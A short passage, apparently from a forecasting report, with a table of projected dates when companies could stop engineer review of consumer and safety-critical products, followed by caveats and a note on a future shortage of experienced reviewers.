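| Consumer goods | 1 to 5 years | 2031 to 2039 | 2029 to 2046 |
| Safety-critical products | 10 to 20 years | 2040 to 2054 | 2038 to 2061 |

These dates mark when a careful company could first stop having engineers review a typical product. Most companies would take longer. The dates also depend on mechanical design improving as fast as software. If it lags by a factor of ten, every date moves one to two years later. An early scandal over unreviewed products, or a law that abolished the licensing exemption, could delay the date for consumer goods, bringing it closer to the dates for safety-critical products.

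Makers of safety-critical products could run short of experienced reviewers. If companies halve their hiring of juniors in 2027, the number of experienced reviewers will start to fall in 2042, but makers of aircraft and medical devices may need them for another decade or more after that. They could recruit engineers that consumer-goods companies no longer need, but someone who has spent 20 years on dishwashers would have a lot to learn before reviewing a jet engine.
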